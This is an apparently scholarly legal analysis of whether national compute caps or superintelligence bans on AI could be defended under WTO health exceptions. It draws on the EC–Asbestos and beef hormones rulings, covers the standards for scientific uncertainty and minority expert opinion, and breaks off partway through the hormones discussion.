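# Precaution and scientific uncertainty in defending limits on AI against catastrophic risk under WTO law

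## Trade rules, AI limits and the health exceptions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main treaties on world trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947, covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, covers services such as banking, telecommunications and data processing. Governments that join the WTO promise not to shut out one another's products and suppliers in certain ways. Both treaties also list reasons for which a government may break those promises. The health exceptions, GATT Article XX(b) and GATS Article XIV(b), cover the protection of human life or health.

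Governments have invoked the WTO's health exceptions over asbestos, cigarettes and retreaded tyres. Some legislators and researchers want to limit or ban the most capable AI models because they fear catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes or enables deaths on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Defending such a limit under the health exceptions would be more unusual, because no such catastrophe has happened and experts disagree about how likely one is. The limit could still keep a foreign company's models off the market, and the company's home government could then complain to the WTO, though the company itself could not because only members can bring cases. No WTO tribunal is known to have ruled on an AI measure, so any account of how the health exceptions would apply to one has to draw on rulings about other subjects.

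### Two laws to argue about

Suppose a WTO member passes two laws. The first, a compute limit, forbids anyone to supply within the member's territory an AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The second, a model ban, forbids anyone to develop, sell or supply an AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, however little computation went into it. The wording of both laws treats foreign and domestic suppliers alike. If another member challenges the laws, it is the complainant, and the member defending them is the respondent.

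A limit that applies to all companies in the same terms can still burden foreign companies more than domestic ones. If no company in the respondent's territory could afford a training run above 10^26 operations, the compute limit would restrict only foreign companies. If the United States passed the same limit, many of the laboratories it restricted would be American, and a charge of protectionism would be much harder to sustain.

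### What real measures look like

Existing law mostly uses compute thresholds to decide which models to monitor, and only rarely to decide which to stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as one with "systemic risk". Its provider may still sell it, but must test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can call on a provider to restrict a model's supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. A withdrawal order would give a trade lawyer more to challenge than the threshold would.

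Two bills in the US Congress set the threshold ten times higher. Under S. 2938, developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which in effect are the model), according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, uses the same figure to define a "frontier model".

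Actual caps appear only in draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would keep AI training below set numbers of operations and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed such proposals and found that regulation would start at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations, depending on the proposal, and that one plan would prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10^25. The lowest and highest starting points differ by a factor of ten thousand. A complainant would surely ask the respondent why it chose its own number.

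Some proposals do not limit the size of a model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies cap the share of their computing power that goes to making models more capable, and they estimate the effect of a 15% cap. Such a cap would barely affect trade unless a government required foreign sellers to meet it as a condition of access to its market.

A model ban has also reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The definition of the banned systems changed between those dates. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill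 to ban artificial superintelligence*, covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying such systems.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence and also systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A tribunal might have to decide whether models already on sale fit that description. The question may never come up, because the bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

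### Which promises the laws could break

Trade law distinguishes between keeping out foreign products and suppliers and regulating one's own market. Pauwelyn's *Rien ne Va Plus?*, a 2005 article on where that line runs, explains that governments may not, in principle, use import bans or quotas. They may regulate what people sell at home more or less as they please, as long as they do not favour domestic products or suppliers.

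Article XI of the GATT prohibits bans and quotas on imports and exports of goods. Article III:4 covers domestic regulation and requires that imported products receive treatment "no less favourable" than like domestic products. A ban on selling a product, whether domestic or imported, could seem to fall under both articles, because customs officers will also turn the product away at the border. Under a note to Article III, a law that applies to both domestic and imported products counts as domestic regulation even if officials enforce it on imports at the border.

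If the respondent's compute limit applied to every household robot with an on-board AI model, foreign or domestic, the complainant would have to plead Article III:4 and show that the law worsened the position of imported robots relative to like domestic ones. Identical wording would not be a defence if every robot above the limit were imported and every robot below it were made locally. Whether products are legally "like" depends largely on whether they compete with each other, and this question decided *EC–Asbestos*, the dispute over France's asbestos ban. Article XI would apply if the respondent stopped imports but let its own manufacturers continue production. It could also cover export controls on AI hardware, which Sanders and Casar list among the policies the United States should pursue to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

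Services work differently because most of the commitments are optional. Each member lists in a schedule the service sectors it has agreed to open and the conditions it has attached. It may restrict foreign suppliers in other sectors without breaching either of the two articles that matter most here. In the listed sectors, GATS Article XVII forbids treating foreign services and suppliers less favourably than like domestic ones, and Article XVI forbids six types of limit on market access unless the schedule reserves them. Four of these are caps on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions, the quantity of output and the number of employees. The other two concern the legal form of a business and the share that foreigners may own.

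Article XVI may cover an even-handed ban on an AI model, even though it does not mention safety rules. In *US–Gambling*, a dispute brought by Antigua and Barbuda, the panel (the WTO's tribunal of first instance) and then the Appellate Body (the standing body that heard appeals from panels) held that a US ban on remote gambling amounted to a limit set at zero. The ban was therefore a market access restriction, whether or not American firms also had to obey it. By the same reasoning, a ban on an AI service in a sector that the respondent had opened sets the permitted number of suppliers, or the permitted output, at zero.

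Pauwelyn thinks the two tribunals got this wrong. He argues that the American law was a technical standard about how suppliers may provide gambling, and that a rule does not become a market access restriction just because it in effect bans some imports. If a future tribunal agreed, an even-handed ban on an AI model would have to satisfy only the less strict rules on domestic regulation. A lawyer advising a government today would still have to assume that the *Gambling* reading holds.

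The compute limit is less like the ban in *Gambling* because it lets a supplier sell any number of AI services to any number of customers, provided that the models behind them are small enough. The complainant would answer that the United States also allowed a great deal of gambling and still lost over the part it prohibited. A panel could accept either argument.

A licensing scheme, such as approval before deployment, raises an extra difficulty under GATS Article VI. In sectors that a member has opened, its licensing and technical requirements may not undo its commitments through unnecessary barriers that nobody could reasonably have expected when it made those commitments. Most members made their commitments in the 1990s, when few negotiators can have expected licences for AI models.

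The health exceptions matter only if the complainant first establishes a breach. Otherwise, the respondent has nothing to justify. For a government with an even-handed law, contesting the breach may well be the best defence.

### A good, a service or part of a product

Which of these rules apply depends on whether trade law classifies an AI model as a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls the classification unresolved, argues that treating all generative AI as goods is untenable, and builds its analysis on services. Treating AI as a service seems right for a chatbot that runs on a foreign company's servers, but it fits less well when the model is imported inside a machine.

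| How the model reaches the buyer | Rules most likely to apply | Health exception |
|---|---|---|
| Over the internet, from the supplier's servers | GATS Articles XVI and XVII, only in sectors the respondent has opened | GATS XIV(b) |
| Inside a robot, car or phone | GATT Articles III:4 and XI, plus the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade | GATT XX(b) |
| As downloadable weights | Disputed: a digital product with no physical carrier | Depends on the answer |

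The choice matters because the GATT protects all products automatically, while the two GATS articles protect only what a government has put in its schedule. At least 77 members have made commitments on data processing services, so many governments could not reply that they had promised nothing. Pointing out that schedules from the 1990s do not mention AI would not help much either, because in a dispute over China's rules on audiovisual products, the Appellate Body held that a general commitment can cover electronic delivery even if that was not feasible when China made the commitment.

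It is also unclear which service a model provides. An AI that diagnoses skin cancer probably counts as a medical service, so a government that has opened data processing but not medicine has promised the AI's supplier little. A general-purpose model gives legal help, writes software and answers medical questions, so a ban on it affects many sectors. A complainant would need only one sector that the respondent had opened fully.

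The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules on the characteristics of goods, or on production methods related to those characteristics. It would apply if the compute limit covered robots or cars with AI models inside them, though the parties could dispute whether the computation used in training is a characteristic of a robot. Unlike the GATT, the agreement prohibits even non-discriminatory rules from restricting trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, and the complainant must prove that a rule does so. Governments have already notified AI rules to the WTO's TBT Committee, as da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) describes in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, but whether AI fits the agreement remains open. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) found that an existing law, the EU's AI Act, could conflict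 with both the GATS and the TBT Agreement by prohibiting some AI systems outright.

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement, covers measures against pests, diseases and harmful substances in food, drink and animal feed, so it does not govern AI. It is relevant here only because much of what WTO tribunals have said about scientific uncertainty comes from cases in which they applied it.

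### The words of the exceptions

GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV both allow a government to adopt or enforce measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Each list of exceptions opens with a clause that trade lawyers call the chapeau. The GATT chapeau rules out measures applied in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as "a disguised restriction on international trade". The GATS chapeau closely matches it, but refers to "like conditions" and "trade in services".

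Tribunals first ask whether the government designed the measure to protect life or health. Statements by the sponsors of the superintelligence ban would help show that aim. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar spoke of a risk to American lives, and the release warned of bioweapons that might kill tens of millions of people. Sanders also told reporters, according to Roll Call, that AI could endanger democratic institutions and the global financial system. The health exceptions do not cover those dangers, so a respondent would want its statute to tie the ban to deaths.

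The tribunal next decides whether the measure is necessary. It weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with any reasonably available alternative, meaning a less trade-restrictive step that the respondent could actually take to reach the same degree of safety. A complainant might propose compulsory testing before release instead of the model ban, or a rule based on what a model can do instead of the compute limit. The respondent would have to explain why neither alternative would keep its population as safe.

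Only if a measure passes the necessity test does the tribunal turn to the opening clause and examine how the government applies the measure. In *US–Gambling*, as Pauwelyn recounts, the American defence of public morals and public order failed on appeal only at this last step. The Appellate Body was not convinced that the United States treated foreign and domestic suppliers equally under its Interstate Horseracing Act. An AI law could fail in the same way. A compute limit that exempts one national laboratory, or a ban that officials enforce against foreign models while giving local developers time to adjust, would invite the objection that the danger cannot be so grave if the government tolerates it at home.

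The burden of proof shifts during the case. The complainant must first prove a breach. The respondent must then prove that the exception applies, including the conditions of the opening clause. The complainant must identify any alternative measure, and the respondent must then show why it would not be adequate. When the danger has never materialised, a gap in the evidence on the limit's aim or necessity will usually count against the government defending it.

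Both treaties also have a security exception, in GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis*. It covers action that a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. A government might invoke it to defend an AI limit, perhaps before invoking the health exception, but the two exceptions have different tests.

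### How often the exceptions succeed

In the best-known count, Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, found that only two of 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in the WTO's first 26 years had succeeded. Both concerned the conservation of natural resources, not human life or health. Rangel wrote for Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that campaigns to change these rules, so this is a critic's count, and it covers rulings only up to February 2022.

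In eight of the 48 cases, the tribunal never reached the substance of the exception. Of the remaining 40 defences, nine failed because the measure did not fit the subject of the exception, and 17 because it was not "necessary" (or, under some of the other exceptions, not sufficiently related to its aim). Of the 14 that reached the opening clause, 12 failed there. Rangel found only one defence based on health or natural resources that failed on subject matter. A government that says its law is meant to save lives can therefore expect a tribunal to accept that purpose. Proving that the law is necessary and that it is applied even-handedly, as the opening clause requires, is much harder.

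The 96% failure rate for the exceptions still overstates the odds against a respondent. Governments choose which measures to challenge and tend to pick those they expect to beat. By Rangel's figures, respondents lose about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, which makes the 96% look less peculiar. The count also leaves out *EC–Asbestos*, the ruling that a government with a health-based ban would most want to cite. The Appellate Body agreed there that France's ban met the terms of the health exception, but it had also found no breach, so Rangel, defensibly, did not score the case as a success for the exceptions.

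### Who would decide

A dispute over either law would start before a panel, normally three people whom the WTO appoints for that case. A government can block another member's first request for a panel, but it cannot block the second on its own. On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American import duties.

The WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage dispute process since 11 December 2019, as the EU (2026) told other members in July. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* traces the Appellate Body's end to the first Trump administration, which refused to let the WTO replace the body's members as they retired, and notes that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy. At the November meeting, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 WTO members proposed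 for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again declined. It maintains that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to.

A party that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose seats are all vacant. WTO members then cannot adopt the panel's report, so it is not binding.

Some governments get around this through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), whose participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a statement by MPIA members, lists 34 participants as of March 2026, counting the EU once. They include China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India. If China complained that the European Commission had wrongly forced a Chinese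 model off the EU market, the case could go from a panel to arbitration and end in a binding result. If China complained about an American superintelligence ban, the United States could lose before the panel, appeal into the void and leave its law in place. The EU could also appeal into the void if it lost a case brought by the United States.

Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years. WTO members met in October 2026 to discuss, among other things, making panel reports final, which would abolish appeals. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged that the wider reform talks that month offered many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. Meanwhile, panels and arbitrators still reason from the Appellate Body's old reports, so its rulings on asbestos and hormones would shape an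 AI case whoever heard it.

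## EC–Asbestos: a ban on a proven hazard

In *EC–Asbestos*, Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, and both the panel and the Appellate Body held that the ban was necessary to protect human life or health. A government that cited the case to defend a ban on an AI model would have to address the obvious difference that asbestos had been killing people for decades before France banned it.

### The ban and Canada's complaint

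Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that withstands heat and many chemicals, so manufacturers mixed it into cement, insulation and brake linings. Canada objected to the ban on one variety, chrysotile or white asbestos. By its own figures in the WTO panel's report, *European Communities* (2000), Canada had sold France between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes of chrysotile a year. In 1997, the first year of the ban, it sold 18 tonnes.

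France adopted the decree on 24 December 1996, and it took effect on 1 January 1997. Its text, which the Appellate Body reproduced in the WTO's *European Communities* (2001), banned making, importing or selling asbestos fibres or products containing them. Certain existing chrysotile products could stay on the market if no substitute did the same job safely and with less risk to workers. Ministers had to list these exceptions and review the list every year, and a business that relied on one had to file a declaration with evidence that it qualified. According to Canada, there were four exceptions, all temporary, and the ban would become total on 1 January 2002.

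Canada did not deny that France could protect its population. It argued that asbestos deaths in France were caused by older practices, above all spraying buildings with more dangerous kinds of asbestos as fireproofing, and that modern chrysotile bound in cement posed no detectable risk. It said French ministers had given in to a media panic. Brazil, which also exported chrysotile to France, told the WTO panel that this was a test case for bans on products that people can use safely with proper precautions. It also said that an American appeals court had already rejected a similar US ban because the government could not justify it scientifically.

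The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then called in the WTO, defended the decree for France. It won before both tribunals, though on different grounds.

| Question | Panel, September 2000 | Appellate Body, March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the TBT Agreement cover the ban? | No, only the exceptions to it | Yes, it covers the decree as a whole |
| Are chrysotile and its substitutes "like products"? | Yes | Canada did not prove it |
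| Did France breach GATT Article III:4? | Yes | Canada did not prove it |
| Does the ban meet the terms of Article XX(b)? | Yes | Yes |

The Appellate Body did not decide whether the decree complied with the TBT Agreement, so the case does not show that a ban can pass that agreement's separate test.

The panel also found that France had met the conditions of Article XX's opening clause. The decree banned asbestos wherever it came from, including France, and its exceptions depended on whether a substitute existed, not on the supplier's nationality. Canada complained that the ban favoured French makers of substitutes, but it never argued that French officials had applied the exceptions unfairly. An AI law with exceptions would be easier to defend if it copied this design.

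### The evidence against chrysotile

The International Agency for Research on Cancer has listed chrysotile as a proven carcinogen since 1977. The WTO panel's experts confirmed that it causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs, and that the mortality rate for these cancers is close to 100 per cent. Nobody had identified a level of exposure below which the risk of either cancer disappeared. Canada accepted a link with lung cancer, possibly an indirect one, but denied that chrysotile causes mesothelioma.

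France relied on a report by INSERM, its national medical research institute, which attributed 1,950 deaths in France in 1996 to asbestos: 1,200 from lung cancer and 750 from mesothelioma. These figures come from the WTO report's summary of Canada's case, and Canada disputed the counts for both diseases. Researchers had linked 5.7 per cent of lung cancers in Glasgow to asbestos, and INSERM applied that share to the whole of France. Canada calculated that using the share of about 4 per cent implied by INSERM's own risk estimates would reduce the 1,200 lung cancer deaths to 864. It also cited French estimates of 600 mesothelioma deaths, up to 30 per cent of which were unrelated to asbestos.

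Canada's better point was that the people who died in 1996 had inhaled the fibres decades earlier, so their deaths were little evidence about the cement products on sale in the 1990s. Even so, Canada was disputing how many hundreds of people asbestos had killed in a single year.

The panel adopted neither total when it applied the health exception. It considered how people work on asbestos cement and found that cutting and grinding release the fibres. The EC gave the example of a roofing worker whose exposure peaked at 41 fibres per millilitre of air. The French limit before the ban was 0.1. France had several hundred thousand building workers, as well as people who did their own repairs at home.

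No study had examined building workers specifically. Canada argued that chrysotile had done limited harm among Quebec miners and asbestos workers. The WTO panel's experts doubted some of the Quebec exposure data and preferred a study of textile workers in Charleston, South Carolina. They also approved of a linear model that estimates the harm at low doses from the harm measured at high ones. On that basis, the panel found that a public health official might reasonably see a real risk even in low and occasional exposure.

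This part of the case should encourage an AI regulator, because the panel let a government infer a danger to one group from deaths in another, and at doses for which there was little direct evidence. But the inference started from documented deaths, and a government that fears an unprecedented catastrophe has no such deaths to infer from.

### Canada's four arguments on necessity

On appeal, Canada made four arguments against the finding that the ban was "necessary". The first was that the evidence did not show that chrysotile cement was dangerous. The WTO Appellate Body replied that weighing evidence was the panel's job, and that it would interfere only if the panel had exceeded its discretion. The panel clearly had not, since all four of its experts agreed that chrysotile cement was a risk to health. The same deference would work against a government defending limits on AI if a panel found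 the evidence of catastrophic risk too thin, because the government would have little prospect of changing that finding on appeal.

Canada next argued that the panel should have quantified the risk. The Appellate Body held that Article XX(b) does not require this and that a risk assessment may be either quantitative or qualitative. This matters for AI because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a catastrophe. But the ruling does not let a government rely on speculation. Canada had accused the panel of simply adopting the French authorities' hypotheses, and the Appellate Body rejected the charge because the panel had identified particular diseases, established how serious they were and found no safe threshold.

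Canada also argued that France's aim to "halt" the spread of asbestos-related health risks rested on a false premise, since the substitutes (mainly glass, cellulose and a synthetic fibre called PVA) might be harmful too. The Appellate Body answered that WTO members may choose their own level of protection. The evidence indicated that the substitutes were less dangerous than chrysotile, though it did not show that they were harmless, and France could legitimately stop a highly risky product while allowing a less risky one in its place. The panel had reasoned that governments could never legislate on public health if they had to wait for certainty about every substitute before acting on a definite risk.

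Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, concluded that regulators "can set the desired level of protection of health", in a statement quoted by the anti-asbestos campaign IBAS. Lamy spoke for the winning side, but the ruling does support him on this point. It is harder to say whether a government may also insist on zero risk when the danger is remote.

The reasoning on substitutes is relevant to a compute limit because such a limit leaves smaller models on the market. Some of those models will be dangerous in their own ways, and a complainant would surely raise this. Under the asbestos reasoning, that would not defeat the limit if the respondent could show that the permitted models are less dangerous than the banned ones. France had World Health Organization classifications and animal studies to prove the equivalent point about fibres.

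Canada's last argument was that France could have chosen "controlled use" instead of a ban. People would go on using chrysotile but would work with special tools, protect their airways and decontaminate their clothes and equipment. Canada claimed that France could reject this option only if it was impossible to carry out. The Appellate Body disagreed and asked whether France could reasonably be expected to use the alternative to reach its chosen level of protection. It added that the more vital the interest at stake, the easier it is to accept a measure as necessary, and it described the preservation of human life as "vital and important in the highest degree".

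Controlled use failed that test on the facts. The panel had found that its effectiveness was unproven in general and especially doubtful in the building industry and among home renovators, the most important users of chrysotile cement. Even where employers applied it well, workers could face a significant risk. The WTO Appellate Body concluded that France could not be expected to adopt an alternative that would continue the risk it wanted to halt.

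France won this point on the evidence as well as on the strictness of its goal. If the evidence had shown that masks and special tools kept builders safe, controlled use would have achieved the same goal with less damage to trade, and France could have lost. The panel also said it expected a country with France's administrative resources to spend what its health policy required. A rich country defending limits on AI could likewise expect a panel to reject the argument that safety testing or supervision of models is too expensive. It would need evidence that such measures leave the danger in place.

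### When most experts disagree

Canada also objected to how the panel had handled conflicting science. It argued that the panel should have decided on the balance of probabilities, which would have meant judging which side's evidence was weightier. The panel had declined to arbitrate between scientific opinions and had asked only whether there was enough evidence to conclude that a risk existed and that the French measures were necessary.

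The WTO Appellate Body supported the panel and, in paragraph 178 of its report, borrowed a rule from the beef hormones dispute. A government setting health policy may rely in good faith on scientific sources that represent "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" and does not have to follow majority scientific opinion automatically. A panel therefore need not decide a case under Article XX(b) on the preponderance of the evidence.

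Paragraph 178 may be the most valuable part of the case for an AI regulator. Suppose most of the experts in a dispute over a ban on an AI model thought a catastrophe very unlikely, while a minority of respected researchers considered it a serious possibility. The respondent could cite the paragraph to argue that it was free to act on the minority view. The complainant would have to show that the minority was not qualified or respected, that the respondent had not relied on it in good faith, or that its opinion did not support a measure as drastic as a ban.

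Paragraph 178 allows a panel to side with a minority scientific view but does not require it to, and the respondent still has to prove its defence. France also did not need the rule. The EC had insisted that its evidence represented the unanimous view of the panel's four experts and of every international institution that had evaluated asbestos. The Appellate Body had already found that the panel acted within its discretion, and it offered the rule as an additional reason. A complainant in an AI case could fairly point out that the government in *EC–Asbestos* was not relying on a minority view, so the case did not test the rule.

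Dr Henderson, one of the WTO panel's experts, would have gone further. He told the panel that neither side was likely to concede that the other had proved its case, and that the real question was whether independent and reputable opinion held that the possible risks of chrysotile, or the uncertainty about them, justified restricting it. He connected this with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm.

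Henderson was advising on science, and the panel did not adopt his test. It looked for evidence of the risk itself. Under his test, a government defending an AI limit would mainly have to show that enough serious people were worried. The opinions he had in mind were also mostly those of institutions. He listed several, including the World Health Organization and national health authorities in Australia, Britain and France. An open letter signed by individual researchers would carry less weight than a list like that.

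### Danger and the "like products" test

Health risk also came up at an earlier stage, when the tribunals asked whether chrysotile and its substitutes were like products. If they were not, France could treat them differently without breaching Article III:4. Tribunals usually compare products by their physical properties, uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and customs classification. The panel refused to consider danger under any of these four criteria because it thought doing so would make Article XX(b) largely redundant.

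The WTO Appellate Body reversed this. It treated chrysotile's capacity to cause cancer as a defining physical property, and thought a known carcinogen was also likely to deter buyers. Because the fibres were physically so different, Canada faced a very heavy burden in proving that they competed. Canada had offered no evidence about buyers' preferences, which it considered irrelevant.

A respondent could apply the same reasoning to AI by arguing that a dangerous capability is a property of a model, just as toxicity is a property of a fibre. Two household robots might differ only in the model inside them, one trained with more than 10^26 operations and the other with fewer. The respondent's argument would be strong if tests showed that the first model could help a novice make a pathogen and the second could not. It would be weaker if the respondent had only the number of operations, which describes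 how the developer made the model and does not prove anything about what the model can do.

Competition between the two robots would be the bigger obstacle. Asbestos endangers the people who install it and live with it, so a builder has a selfish reason to choose something else, and a manufacturer has to worry about lawsuits. A catastrophe caused by AI would mostly kill people who had never bought the robot, so many buyers might prefer the more capable model, and the complainant could use sales figures to show that the two robots compete. The Appellate Body noted that people keep using tobacco even though they know it is dangerous.

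One of the three Appellate Body members who heard the appeal doubted that competition should matter so much, and would have declared the fibres unlike based on the cancer evidence alone. That approach would suit an AI regulator much better. But the member limited it to asbestos, where the scientific evidence was "practically overwhelming", and the other two did not accept it even there.

The ruling also concerned goods. A panel might extend it to "like" services under GATS Article XVII, though nothing in *EC–Asbestos* requires this. The ruling would not help a government defend against a claim under GATS Article XVI, which involves no comparison with domestic suppliers.

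### A known hazard and a disputed one

The tribunals left France free to choose its level of health protection, but only if a risk existed. The WTO panel reasoned that a policy cannot "protect" health unless there is something to protect it from, so it looked for evidence of a risk before it considered whether the ban was necessary. It used the scientific evidence to decide whether there was a risk and whether an alternative would work, and France could not settle either question by choosing to be cautious. The panel added that if the hazard had proved smaller than the EC alleged, less vigorous measures might have been justified.

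Canada made it easier for France to establish a risk by accepting that chrysotile fibres are dangerous in themselves. It denied only that fibres enclosed in high-density cement put anyone at risk, so the parties were arguing about exposure and dose. The WTO Appellate Body described France's aim as eliminating or reducing the "well-known" and life-threatening risks of asbestos, and gave that aim the highest importance.

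In an AI dispute, the complainant could accept the ruling in *EC–Asbestos* but deny that it applied, arguing that without a past catastrophe the government has no established risk against which to choose a level of protection. The ruling does not resolve that objection, because nobody in the case denied that asbestos kills. It shows how much latitude a government has when the degree of a demonstrated hazard is at issue, but not what happens when the hazard's existence is disputed.

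The respondent's best reply might be to define the hazard more narrowly, as something testers can observe rather than as human extinction. It could point to a model's ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon, which would correspond to the fibre's toxicity. The remaining doubts about who would get the model and what they would do with it would then be more like Canada's doubts about exposure. The respondent would also have to accept a narrower law, because a ban on every system that exceeds human cognitive ability could cover models that no test had connected with weapons.

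## The hormones disputes: what counts as a risk

The hormones disputes began when the EC banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Both sides in *EC–Asbestos* accepted that asbestos kills, but here the United States and Canada denied that the EC had shown the beef to be dangerous. The Appellate Body therefore had to decide what a government must know about a danger before it counts as a risk.

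It did so under the SPS Agreement, which covers food safety, rather than under the health exceptions. Article 2.2 forbids governments from maintaining a food safety measure "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 requires them to base the measure on a risk assessment, a systematic evaluation of the possible harm. *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017) reprints a WTO Secretariat introduction that explains why negotiators wanted such rules. The negotiators expected other trade barriers to fall and feared that governments would then use food safety to protect their own farmers, because technical restrictions are especially hard for other countries to challenge.

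### The ban and the first case

The dispute concerned six hormones that make cattle grow faster. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. According to the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the EC first legislated in 1981, banning the use of hormones on farm animals and the sale of meat from treated animals, European or imported. Member states could continue to permit five of the six for growth promotion until the EC had studied their effects, and a 1988 directive ended that exception. Vets could still use some hormones as medicine.

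The WTO set up panels for the United States and Canada in 1996, and the same three people served on both. By then the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, had accepted five of the hormones for growth promotion if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The EC wanted more protection than Codex offered. The SPS Agreement allows this, but only if a risk assessment supports the stricter measure.

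The panel ruled against the EC on three grounds in August 1997, and the Appellate Body reversed two of them in January 1998. It rejected the finding that the EC's levels of protection varied between substances in a way that discriminated or disguised a trade restriction. It also refused to treat a stricter standard than Codex's as an exception that a government must justify. It upheld the finding that no risk assessment supported the ban, so the EC still lost.

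### Possible, not probable

For substances in food, the SPS Agreement defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential" for harm to health. The panel had used "potential" and "probability" interchangeably. In paragraph 184 of its report, the Appellate Body objected that "potential" means possibility, while "probability" implies a higher threshold and introduces a quantitative test. A government restricting a food additive therefore does not have to show that harm is likely. The definition is stricter for pests and animal or plant diseases, where the government must evaluate the "likelihood" that they will enter or spread.

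In paragraph 186, the Appellate Body found nothing in the agreement that requires a risk assessment to establish a minimum magnitude of risk. But it agreed with the panel that theoretical uncertainty does not count as a risk that a government can assess. This uncertainty always remains, because science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone. The risk has to be ascertainable, since otherwise the government could neither know nor demonstrate that it exists.

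The size of a danger therefore does not determine whether it is an ascertainable or a theoretical risk. A one in ten million chance of cancer could be ascertainable if researchers had investigated how the cancer arises, while a much more serious danger would be theoretical if the only argument for it was that nobody had ruled it out.

The parties also disagreed about what an assessment may include. The panel had separated risk assessment, which it considered scientific, from "risk management", which it considered a matter of policy. The WTO Appellate Body pointed out that the term "risk management" does not appear in the agreement. It accepted that an assessment must be systematic, disciplined and objective, but refused to limit it to what a laboratory can measure. It said in paragraph 187 that the risk to be evaluated also includes risk in "the real world where people live and work and die".

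One risk in the dispute was misuse. Farmers might give cattle too much of a hormone, and inspectors might fail to catch them. The panel had excluded such dangers as questions of policy, but the Appellate Body called excluding them in advance a fundamental legal error. A government that feared people's misuse of an AI model more than what the model would do by itself would want to cite this part of the ruling.

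The Appellate Body held in paragraph 193 that there must be a "rational relationship" between the risk assessment and the measure, which means that the results of the assessment must reasonably support the measure. The government can use an assessment by another WTO member or an international organisation. It also does not have to prove that its legislators consulted the science before they voted. The panel had demanded such proof, but the Appellate Body found no basis for it in the text. An assessment may be late, but in a later case about Japanese restrictions on apples, the Appellate Body warned that governments should not tailor one to justify a decision they have already made.

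Paragraph 194 contains the rule on minority scientific opinion that the Appellate Body later borrowed for *EC–Asbestos*. Relying on such an opinion does not by itself break the link between assessment and measure, especially where the risk is life-threatening and appears to be "a clear and imminent threat". The complainant in an AI case would stress the word "imminent". But "especially" suggests that imminence strengthens a government's position and is not required, and the Appellate Body left out the phrase "clear and imminent threat" when it restated the rule for asbestos. Still, paragraph 194 would help a government that expects a catastrophe soon more than one that expects it only in some later decade.

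### Why the ban still failed

By this point the EC had won most of the arguments about what the law requires. It lost on its evidence.

The EC had defended its ban with expert reviews from the 1980s, the proceedings of two scientific conferences, and articles and opinions by individual scientists. Of these sources, the studies that looked specifically at five of the hormones as growth promoters all concluded that their use was safe if farmers followed good practice.

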